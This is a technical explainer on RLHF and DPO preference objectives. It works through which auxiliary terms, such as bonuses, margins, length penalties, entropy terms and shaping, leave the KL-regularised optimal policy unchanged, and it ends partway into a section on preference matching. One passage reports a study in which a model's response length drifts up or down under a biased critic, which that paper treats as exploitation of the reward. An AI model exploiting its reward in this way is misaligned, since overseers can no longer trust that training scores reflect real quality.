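# Which auxiliary terms added to preference objectives leave the optimal policy unchanged

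## Preference objectives and the policy they aim at

Preference training adjusts a language model so that it produces more of the responses people choose. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring model to these comparisons and train the language model to score well. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they fit the language model to the comparisons directly, without a scoring model. Both methods optimise a mathematical objective, to which practitioners usually add bonuses for partial progress, margins, length penalties, or terms that keep good text likely. Some additions change which behaviour is best under the objective, some change only how training proceeds, and some do little except lower the reported loss.

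In *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) train a small model to learn from a large "teacher" that has already been through DPO. They use the teacher to estimate how promising a partial response is, and put the change in that estimate at each token inside the small model's DPO loss. This term follows potential-based shaping, a reinforcement learning method for adding rewards without changing the best behaviour, and they claim that it leaves DPO's optimal policy unchanged. On MT-Bench, where another language model grades the answers, their one-billion-parameter student scored 3.97, against 3.70 for plain DPO.

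Neither the training loss nor a benchmark can show whether adding an auxiliary term to a preference objective has changed the optimal policy. The new loss includes the added term, so a value below the old level doesn't answer the question. A benchmark gain could come from the course of training or the limits of the data and the model, with the optimal policy unchanged, or from a different optimal policy that happens to suit the benchmark. Only algebra can show whether the optimal policy is the same, and it has to start from an exact account of the original objective's optimal policy.

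### Rewards from comparisons

A policy π gives, for each prompt x, a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. A language model is a policy. A reward function r(x, y) gives each pair of prompt and response a single number, higher for better responses.

Annotators do not supply such numbers; they supply choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two rewards:

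P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To fit a reward model, developers choose the r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. The predicted probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

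*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes two ways in which real preferences violate the model. People's choices can run in cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), and different annotators want different things. The standard derivations still assume the model, so a proof that an added term leaves the optimal policy unchanged usually assumes it too.

### The target policy

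Given a reward, the simplest aim would be to maximise it. For a policy free to take any form, that means always giving the top-scoring response, with no variety at all, and trusting a learned score in places where nobody has checked it. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy πref, a fixed model that is usually the language model as it stood before preference training. For one prompt, the objective is to maximise

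J(π) = (average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ πref).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The weight β controls how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from πref. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty, according to Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

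This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β). The products do not sum to one, so divide them by their total, Z(x) = Σ πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), with the sum running over all responses. The result is a proper policy:

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

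To see that nothing beats it, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this into J, and the reference policy drops out:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the objective is lower by β · KL(π ‖ π*) for any other policy π.

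The target policy, π*, is the policy that maximises the original objective exactly, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. No trained model reaches it. An auxiliary term can leave the target policy unchanged and still make the model produced by a finite training run better or worse.

A small example makes this concrete. Take one prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, and set β = 1.

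| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

The products sum to Z = 2.793, and dividing by that gives the last column. The target policy gives C a little over half the probability, but A keeps some because the reference policy favored it. The target policy scores 1.03 on the objective, compared with 0.70 for staying at the reference policy and 0.39 for always answering C (a reward of 2, less a drift penalty of 1.61). Halving β to 0.5 reduces the penalty for drift and moves the target to about (0.037, 0.163, 0.801).

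If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the target policy does too, however high the response's reward. The target policy therefore depends on the reference policy as well as the reward.

### From the target policy to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the formula for the reward in terms of the target policy. The awkward part of that formula is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for real text. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both:

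r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π*(y_w|x)/πref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/πref(y_l|x)).

The normalising constant has cancelled. What remains is a prediction of human choices in terms of two policies, with no separate reward. Replace the unknown π* by the model in training, πθ, and ask for the πθ that makes the recorded choices most probable. That gives the DPO loss, an average over comparisons of

−log σ(β log(πθ(y_w|x)/πref(y_w|x)) − β log(πθ(y_l|x)/πref(y_l|x))).

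The quantity β log(πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x)) is the implicit reward, the score that the policy assigns to a response by making it more or less likely than the reference policy does. At the target policy in the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Each is lower than the original reward (0, 1 and 2, respectively) by log Z = 1.027, so the gaps between them are the same.

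With enough data, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy. *FestDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to few-step generators, still relies on this result and restates it with the condition that preferences follow Bradley-Terry. The equivalence holds only at the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, whereas RLHF penalizes drift throughout training.

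The data also have to cover the responses. If the comparisons in the example only set B against C, the DPO loss fixes the ratio of C's probability to B's at about 1.81 but does not constrain A's probability. Policies that give A almost all of the probability, or almost none, can then reach the same minimum. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, π* is the only policy that minimizes the loss.

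At the reference policy, every implicit reward is zero, so each response in a pair is predicted to win with probability 1/2 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Even at the target policy, the loss is about 0.510. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, no policy can go lower, because annotators who follow Bradley-Terry sometimes choose the worse response. If the engineer's modified loss were 0.4 on such data, the difference could not have come from a better policy.

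### A response as a sequence of token choices

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, although we have so far treated the response as a single choice. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the steps: π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}), where y_T is the last token. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe this in terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's distribution over that token. The next state is the current state with the new token added to the end, so the transition is deterministic. The reward model usually scores only the finished response, so the reward is zero at every step except the last.

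The two descriptions agree because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The log-ratio of πθ to πref for a whole response is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, and the drift penalty splits up in the same way. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but Lambert explains that RLHF implementations usually do not, and Kwon and colleagues also set the discount factor to 1. Without discounting, token-level rewards affect the target policy only through their sum over the complete response.

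Suppose that A begins with the token "No", while B and C both begin with "Yes" and then diverge. The reference policy gives each opening token probability 0.5. The target policy gives "No" 0.179 and "Yes" 0.821. Neither token earns any reward on its own, so these probabilities reflect rewards that arrive only at the end of the response. After "Yes", the reference policy gives B 0.6 and C 0.4, while the target policy gives them about 0.36 and 0.64. A good estimate of what a partial response will lead to is hard to get early in training, which is why people want to supply one from outside, as Kwon and colleagues did with their teacher.

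### Where an auxiliary term can enter

An auxiliary term is anything a practitioner adds to a preference objective. It can be part of the reward that reinforcement learning maximises, an offset inside the preference loss, a penalty added to that loss, or a term used in fitting the reward model.

Adding a bonus b(x, y) to the reward is the easiest case to analyse, because the derivation above still holds with r + b in place of r. If a length penalty lowers the reward of C by 1 in the example, the target policy becomes about (0.269, 0.439, 0.292), and B becomes the most likely response. A term that depends only on the prompt leaves the target policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. Shaping rewards and many exploration bonuses take the form b(x, y).

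An offset is a quantity added to or subtracted from the reward difference before σ is applied. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the general form, −log σ(r_w − r_l − γ₀), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the winning and losing responses and γ₀ is the margin by which the winner has to lead. The paper treats two DPO variants, ODPO and SimPO, as instances of this form. The teacher term of Kwon and colleagues also sits inside σ. An offset changes how strongly each pair affects the model's updates, since the DPO gradient is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. It is less clear whether an offset also changes the optimal policy. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) shifts each pair's margin in proportion to the difference in some cost between the two responses, and points out that ordinary DPO computes the same loss with a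 reference policy tilted against costly responses. Since πref is a factor in π*, a shift of this kind cannot be assumed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

A penalty is added to the preference loss outside σ, with its own weight. Lambert's example adds to DPO the negative log-likelihood of the winning response, divided by its length, to keep that response likely in absolute terms as well as more likely than the loser. The idea is about as old as DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods from the same period, SLiC-HF and RRHF, that combine a ranking loss with a likelihood term. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI similarly added the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text to the RLHF objective for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. Authors often describe such terms as mere stabilisers. *Beyond Pairs* (2026),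 which trains on graphs of preferences, adds a KL penalty and states that it "does not affect the relative preference structure" of the main loss. The weight of that penalty decays to zero by the end of training, so the final objective no longer contains it, whereas a penalty with a constant weight remains in the final objective.

The reward model is fitted a stage earlier, so a term added there affects the policy only through the learned reward. The developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, subtracted from the reward difference a margin that depended on how strongly annotators preferred the winner. This has the form of an offset, but it acts on r rather than πθ. Xiao and Zhu describe another term, from Eisenstein and colleagues, that penalises the square of the sum of the two rewards in a pair. They print it with a minus sign in a loss that training minimises, but the sign should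 be plus, because otherwise raising both rewards together would lower the loss without limit and leave every predicted choice unchanged. The penalty is meant to fix the constant that comparisons leave free for each prompt. With one pair per prompt it does only that, since the fit can centre the two rewards on zero without changing the gap between them. With three responses it also changes the gaps. If the example's rewards are centred at −1, 0 and 1, the sums for the three pairs are −1, 0 and 1. Two of the pairs still incur the penalty, so the fit reduces it by moving the rewards closer together, which moves the target policy towards the reference.

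## Four meanings of "unchanged"

Moving the example's rewards closer together leaves C the best response, yet it moves the target policy towards the reference. An added term can keep one thing fixed and alter another, so a claim that it leaves the policy "unchanged" is incomplete until it specifies what stays the same. Suppose that an auxiliary term turns the reward r into r′. It might offer any of four guarantees:

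1. *Equal shift*: the average reward of every policy changes by the same amount.
2. *Same ranking*: if one policy has a higher average reward than another under r, it also does under r′.
3. *Same hard optimum*: the set of policies with the highest possible average reward is the same.
4. *Same soft optimum*: the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty, at the same β, is exactly the same distribution over responses.

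The target policy of a preference objective is a soft optimum, so showing that a term leaves the optimal policy of RLHF or DPO unchanged requires the last guarantee. Classical reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, and its best-known invariance results concern the hard optimum.

An equal shift implies the other three guarantees. The KL penalty does not depend on the reward, so if every policy's average reward rises by 5, every policy's J also rises by 5 and the maximiser does not change. The shift can differ between prompts because the policy does not affect which prompts arrive. The same ranking also implies the same hard optimum, because whatever ranks highest stays the same.

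Conversely, if two rewards r and r′ have the same soft optimum π*, they differ only by a prompt-only term. The formula for a reward in terms of its target policy holds for both, with a different Z for each. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves only the difference between the two normalising constants, which is the same for every response to a given prompt. A term added to the reward therefore keeps the soft optimum if and only if it is a prompt-only term, except that the rewards of responses the reference policy never produces can change freely. Rewards that differ only by a prompt-only term form a reward equivalence class, and each class has its own target policy.

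The other implications fail, as small changes to the example's rewards of (0, 1, 2) show.

| New rewards for A, B, C | Equal shift | Same ranking | Same hard optimum | Soft optimum (originally 0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 | yes | yes | yes | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
| 0, 2, 4 | no | yes | yes | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | no | no | yes | 0.126, 0.504, 0.371 |
| 0, 1, 1 | no | no | no | 0.269, 0.439, 0.292 |

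### Doubling the reward

Doubling the reward doubles every policy's average reward, so the ranking of policies and the hard optimum stay the same. But the formula for π* depends on the reward only through the ratio r/β, so doubling r changes the target policy just as halving β did. Doubling β as well would restore the old target. Gleave and Toyer (2022) draw the same distinction for policies with an entropy bonus in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Multiplying the reward by a positive factor never changes the hard-optimal policy, but it tends to make the soft-optimal policy less random if the factor is above one and more random if it is below one.

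Doubling the rewards also changes the ranking of policies if the score includes the KL penalty. Under the original rewards, staying at the reference policy scored higher on J than always answering C. With doubled rewards and the same β, the reference policy scores 1.40 and always answering C scores 2.39, just above the old target policy at 2.38. Anyone proving that a term preserves the ranking of policies therefore has to specify whether the ranking is by average reward or by the full objective J. Preserving the ranking by J is much more demanding, because it preserves π* and so requires an equal shift.

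### Monotone transformations

A monotone transformation keeps the order of the rewards but can change the gaps between them. For example, raising B's reward from 1 to 1.9 leaves C with the highest reward, so the hard optimum stays the same, but the ranking of policies changes. A policy that answers A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time has an average reward of 1.2 under both sets of rewards. Always answering B averages 1 under the original rewards, which is lower, and 1.9 under the new ones, which is higher. In the soft optimum, B overtakes C and becomes the most likely response, although C still has the higher reward.

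Changing β cannot undo this. The original rewards rise by equal steps from A to B and from B to C, and dividing them by any β keeps the steps equal, but the new steps are 1.9 and 0.1.

The bonus of 0.9 for B preserves the hard optimum only because C's reward was already a full point higher. If all three responses had equal rewards, every policy would be hard-optimal, and any bonus that favoured one response would break the tie. So a bonus that preserves the hard optimum for every possible reward must be the same for every response. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove a version of this for sequences of actions. If the policy can choose between any two possible next states, as a language model does by choosing the next token, only potential-based shaping preserves the hard optimum for every reward. For a term designed without knowledge of the reward, the weakest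 of the four guarantees is therefore as demanding as the strongest. Terms that depend on the reward are less restricted. One example is doubling, which adds a second copy of r.

Some developers transform the reward on purpose. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) replaces r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of some acceptable response to the same prompt. This shrinks the gaps between responses that are already much better than the acceptable one. If annotators would prefer response A to the acceptable one 99% of the time, and response B 99.9% of the time, then maximising the raw reward with β = 1 multiplies the reference policy's ratio of B's probability to A's by about 10. The transformed reward multiplies it by about 1.01.

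Wang and colleagues want this change because they doubt that a learned reward can reliably distinguish two such responses. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The transformed reward, which has a different optimal policy, gave higher win rates than the original reward at the same drift from the starting model.

Transforming several rewards before adding them can even change which response is best. Suppose one response beats the acceptable one 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a second beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Both have the same total raw reward. After the transformation, the first response gains a factor of about 1.8 over the second, even though the transformation preserves the order of responses on each property.

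Nonlinear transformations can also make the target policy depend on the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. A reward model that assigns (−1, 0, 1) to the example's responses fits the comparisons exactly as well as one that assigns (0, 1, 2). Applying log σ to the first set gives a target policy of about (0.312, 0.348, 0.339), with B most likely, while applying it to the second gives about (0.387, 0.340, 0.273), with A most likely. Subtracting r_ref before the transformation removes the constant, which is why Wang and colleagues centre the reward.

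### What comparisons can reveal about the reward

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward that do not affect the optimal policies, a noisy policy, or a set of comparisons computed from it. The catalogue shows how much about the reward a given kind of data leaves undetermined, and how much uncertainty about the reward is acceptable for a given use. The theorems are about sequences of states and actions, and they use four main kinds of change.

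- *Potential shaping* assigns a number to each state and adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the present one. Over a whole sequence the intermediate potentials cancel, so if the potential is zero at the end, the total changes only by an amount fixed at the start.
- *Redistribution over next states* applies when one action can have several outcomes. It moves reward between those outcomes and keeps their average the same. When a language model adds a token, the next state is certain, so the only freedom left is to change the rewards of transitions that cannot happen.
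- An *optimality-preserving transformation* gives every state a new value of any size, then sets the rewards so that the best actions achieve that value exactly and all other actions fall short of it. They can fall short by any amount.
- A *mask* changes rewards arbitrarily on a chosen set of transitions, such as those that no policy can reach.

Their Theorem 3.2 shows that, for the hard optimum, knowing every optimal policy determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations. This family is very large because the gaps below the best response can be almost any size. It includes raising B to 1.9 and lowering A to minus a million.

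Theorem 3.3 covers policies with an entropy bonus. Here a much smaller family of reward changes leaves the policy unchanged, consisting of potential shaping and redistribution over next states, but not rescaling. The theorem carries over to a KL penalty because −β · KL(π ‖ πref) equals β times the entropy of π plus β times the average of log πref, and the second part acts as an extra reward that is the same under r and r′. For complete responses, this agrees with the result above that an added term leaves the soft optimum unchanged only if it depends on the prompt alone.

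The ranking of policies falls between these two cases. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two rewards give the same ranking of all policies by average reward if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive constant. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) combines this with Theorem 3.3 to conclude that rewards with the same soft optimum also rank policies in the same way. For the equal shift, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a change to the reward shifts the total reward of every sequence from a given state by the same constant if and only if the change is potential shaping.

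Theorem 3.9 covers the comparisons used in preference training, assuming that annotators compare whole sequences and choose between them with Bradley-Terry noise. Unlimited comparisons determine the reward up to changes on unreachable transitions and potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. The potential must be the same at every starting state because the theorem allows comparisons between sequences that start in different places. Annotators of language models compare two responses to the same prompt, so the potential can also differ between prompts. Their choices therefore don't determine whether the responses to one prompt are better overall than the responses to another, or how a response's reward divides among its tokens.

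Neither gap in the data affects the target policy, provided that the comparisons cover all the responses.

Comparisons reveal the size of reward gaps only because annotators are inconsistent. A wider gap produces a higher win rate, so repeated comparisons of the same pair measure the gap. If annotators always chose the better response, the data would show only how the responses rank, and rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1.9, 2) would fit equally well even though their soft optima differ. Skalse and colleagues note that noisy comparisons are therefore more informative about the reward than noiseless ones, but that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

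*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a more flexible noise model, in which each response has a Gaussian reward with its own mean and spread. Doubling all the means and spreads leaves every choice probability the same, so comparisons no longer fix the scale of the reward. Without the scale, a given β does not correspond to any particular target policy. To recover the scale, the method adds two labels that measure how likely each response is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds. Together these labels determine the mean and spread.

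### When the model cannot reach the target

So far we have assumed that the model can represent any policy and that training runs to the end. The equal shift needs neither assumption. If J′(π) = J(π) + c for every policy, both objectives have the same best policy within any restricted set. They also have the same gradient everywhere, so two runs with exact gradients and the same starting point would pass through the same policies, and stopping both at the same early step would give the same model. Real runs estimate the gradient from samples, and even a constant can change how noisy that estimate is.

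If the ranking of policies by average reward stays the same, so does the best policy within a restricted set, but training can still take a different path to it. For example, without a KL penalty, doubling the reward doubles the gradient, so the policy changes more in the same number of steps.

Preserving only the hard optimum is a much weaker guarantee, because the rewards of the other answers can change freely as long as they stay below the highest. Suppose a model cannot learn to answer C every time, and its best options are to always answer B or to answer A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time. The mixture has the higher expected reward under the original rewards, but always answering B has the higher expected reward under rewards of (0, 1.9, 2).

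Early stopping causes the same problem. Suppose a model has one adjustable score (a logit) for each response and starts at the reference policy. With a step size of 1, the first gradient step under the original rewards raises C's score by 0.26 and B's by 0.09. Under the new rewards, it raises C's score by only 0.21 and B's by 0.28. Without a KL penalty, both runs would eventually settle on C, but a run that stops early can end with a policy that favours B. Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole order of policies for a similar reason, since practical algorithms often fail to find the global optimum.

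For a term added to the reward, keeping the soft optimum is equivalent to an equal shift, and so just as safe. This equivalence fails for terms added elsewhere in the objective. Two objectives can share a maximiser but differ on all other policies, as RLHF and DPO do. The difference between them helps show how a term added inside the DPO loss could affect a real model while leaving π* unchanged.

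In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out which policy each of the two methods reaches with unlimited data when a model cannot represent the truth. They score each policy by J, using the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model can represent π* | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
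| Policy model cannot | RLHF is at least as good | either can win |

The two methods also tie in the last case if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward.

An example with three responses proves that the differences can be strict. Two responses are good and have equal rewards, and the third is bad and has a reward of zero. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy model can only represent policies in which the bad response's log-probability is the average of the other two. Annotators prefer both good responses to the bad one by the same margin, but whenever the model raises one good response above the bad one, it pushes the other below it by the same amount in log-probability. The DPO loss is therefore lowest when all three probabilities stay at one third, however high the reward of the good responses and whatever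 the value of β.

RLHF first learns the true reward and then looks for the best policy that the limited model can express. If the good responses have a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, that policy puts nearly all its probability on one of the two good responses. It scores about 0.89 on J, against 0.67 for DPO's uniform policy. The unrestricted target policy, which splits nearly all its probability between the two good responses, scores 0.96. Collecting fresh comparisons during training does not fix DPO's failure in cases like this, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to J.

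If the reward model is limited instead of the policy model, the result reverses. The fitted reward is then the same for all three responses, so RLHF stays at the reference policy, while DPO reaches the target.

Shi and colleagues also tested the pattern on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, with another GPT-2 model supplying the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better with the weak policy, and an online version of DPO did better with the weak reward model. The models are very small by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

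A policy model that isn't expressive enough may be the more common problem. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a DPO policy's probability for each token has to reflect the value of everything that might follow, as the target policy in the example does when it favours "Yes" as the opening token. Shi and colleagues argue that such a policy is harder for a model of the same size to represent.

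Two methods with the same target policy can also need different amounts of data to learn it. In a two-token task constructed to show this, the first token's reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the squared error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks no faster than d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to roughly (k log d)/n. Both methods have the same target policy in this task, and both models can represent what they need to.

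## Which bonuses on whole responses leave the target policy alone

Adding a bonus b(x, y) to the reward puts r + b in place of r in the formula for the target policy. Since exp((r + b)/β) is exp(r/β) times exp(b/β), the new target is the old one with each probability multiplied by a factor and the total brought back to one:

π*_b(y|x) = π*(y|x) · exp(b(x, y)/β) / M(x),

where M(x) is the average of exp(b(x, y)/β) over responses sampled from π*. The usual name for this reweighting is an exponential tilt.

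The target policy π* and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses, and the factor exp(b/β) cancels if and only if it is the same for all of them. The target policy therefore stays the same if and only if b depends only on the prompt across these responses, which is the earlier condition.

The exemption for responses with zero probability under the reference policy covers almost nothing in practice, because a language model gives every token some probability. A bonus can therefore change the target policy even when it applies only to a very unlikely response. If the reference policy gives a response a probability of 10⁻¹² and β is 0.1, a bonus of 2.8 multiplies the response's weight by more than 10¹².

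When b varies between responses, the odds between any two of them change by a factor of exp((b₁ − b₂)/β). A difference of 0.1 in the bonus multiplies the odds by about 1.1 if β is 1, by 2.7 if β is 0.1, and by 22,000 if β is 0.01. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so a bonus that is small relative to the reward can still change the target policy substantially.

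### What DPO's theorems add

Rafailov and colleagues prove part of this condition on the way to justifying DPO. Their Definition 1 is that of the reward equivalence class.

Lemma 1 shows that rewards in the same class predict the same preferences, both for pairs and for longer rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry. Lemma 2 shows that these rewards also have the same target policy.

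Theorem 1 shows that DPO loses no generality by fitting a policy instead of a reward. If the reference policy gives every response positive probability, each class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this reward. In the running example, (0, 1, 2) and (5, 6, 7) both become (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973), the implicit rewards at the target policy. Each class has only one reward of this form (Proposition 1).

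Lemma 2 is only the "if" half of the condition, so a designer who cites it to show that an auxiliary term is harmless also has to show that the term depends on the prompt alone.

### The new targets for common terms

The table applies the algebra to the example, with β = 1 and an original target of (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The values from each formula must still be divided by their total. The three responses are 100, 150 and 300 tokens long, and a second model, q, gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

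| Added term | New target, before normalising | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty, 0.01 per token | π* · exp(−0.01 · length/β) | 0.419, 0.414, 0.167 |
| Entropy bonus, weight w = 1 | π* to the power β/(β + w) | 0.250, 0.320, 0.430 |
| Log-likelihood under q, weight λ = 1 | π* · q^(λ/β) | 0.113, 0.553, 0.334 |
| Second KL penalty, towards q, weight λ = 1 | (πref^β · q^λ · exp(r))^(1/(β + λ)) | 0.203, 0.449, 0.349 |
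| Minus the prompt's average reward | π* | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |

The length penalty cuts the average response from about 220 tokens to 154 and makes A, the worst response, the most likely. The new target scores 0.72 on the original objective, barely more than the reference policy's 0.70. A length penalty would leave the target policy unchanged only if all responses to a prompt had the same length. Penalties used in practice are smaller, but so is β. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) includes a baseline that uses PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, with a penalty of 0.001 per token. With β at 0.1, that penalty multiplies the odds of a response by 0.14 for every 200 extra tokens. With β at 0.01, the factor is about two billionths.

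An entropy bonus needs its own calculation because it depends on the policy as well as the response. Entropy is the average of −log π(y|x), and it is highest when all responses are equally likely. The KL penalty already contains an entropy term with weight β, so the bonus raises that weight to β + w. The new target is the old one raised to the power β/(β + w), which flattens the distribution without changing which response is most likely. The target stays the same only if it was already uniform.

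Doubling β to 2 gives about (0.325, 0.322, 0.353), which is closer to the reference policy, whereas a larger entropy bonus moves all three probabilities towards one third. Slocum and colleagues note that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than the ones they study. An entropy weight of 0.001 with a β of 0.1 raises the target to the power 0.99, so the target does change, but only slightly for most pairs of responses.

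A bonus for likelihood under a second model q multiplies the reference policy by a power of q. The target policy then gives zero probability to any response that either model gives zero probability. The bonus leaves the target unchanged only when q is uniform over the responses. A second KL penalty, toward q, adds an entropy term as well as the likelihood bonus, so it replaces the reference policy with a weighted geometric mean of the two models and weakens the effect of the reward. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that mix KL penalties in this way to make alignment more diverse and less biased.

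Every bonus on whole responses is equivalent to changing the reference policy from πref to πref · exp(b/β). *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) uses this to combine human preferences with a designer's own goals, such as readability or low toxicity. It scores each response by R(x, y) − V(x), where R measures the designer's goals and V estimates R's value for the prompt. Of the two terms, only R affects the target policy, because V depends only on the prompt and cancels out.

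Subtracting a prompt's average reward from the reward of each response also leaves the target policy unchanged, because the subtracted amount cancels. In the example, the average under the reference policy is 0.7, so the rewards become (−0.7, 0.3, 1.3). The subtraction is still useful. Rafailov and colleagues point out that without such a baseline, the gradient estimates can vary so much that learning becomes unstable.

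*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average reward under the current policy, which changes as the policy trains. This works if each update treats the average as a fixed number. If the average were part of the objective, r minus its average would itself average zero for every policy, and only the KL penalty would remain. The guide also presents a setting in TRL, a training library, as an implementation of centring, but that setting adds a penalty on non-zero mean rewards to the reward model's loss. Unlike subtracting a constant, this kind of penalty can shrink the gaps between rewards, as the squared-sum penalty did earlier.

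### Correcting a reward that is wrong about length

Changing the target policy is an improvement if the learned reward is biased. Suppose the example's rewards of (0, 1, 2) include an unwarranted 0.005 for every token. The true rewards are then (−0.5, 0.25, 0.5), and the right target is about (0.298, 0.378, 0.324). A penalty of 0.005 per token restores this target exactly, while the penalty of 0.01 overcorrects. Developers can calculate the effect of a given penalty, but they have to estimate the bias to choose the right size.

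*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how sensitive training can be to that estimate. The method rewards a model with the score of a critic, which is trained to estimate whether an answer is correct. This critic was biased towards short answers. With four strengths of correction, from none to full, response length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6% during training. The paper treats both the shortening and the lengthening as exploitation of the reward. Yet the fully corrected run, where length increased most, scored 29.2% on the AIME 2026 mathematics test, the highest score in the paper. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a correction is the right size.

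An estimate can also fail on new kinds of response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to reward models on responses unlike those used to fit it. For one eight-billion-parameter model, the correction strengthened the bias it was supposed to remove, raising the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.369 to 0.441.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists dividing the reward by the response's length as another remedy. In the example, this makes B and C tie at 0.0067 and shrinks the gaps between rewards so much that the target almost returns to the reference policy. It also breaks the equivalence classes, because the result depends on a constant added to the rewards, which comparisons cannot determine. The rewards (5, 6, 7) have the same target as (0, 1, 2), but dividing them by length gives (0.05, 0.04, 0.023), which makes A the best response.

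### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, want a different target even when the reward is perfect. They argue that a model should give responses in proportion to people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, the model should choose it 60% of the time when choosing between the two. They call a policy with this property *preference matching*, and under Bradley-Terry it has the form

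π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), with the sum over all responses y′.

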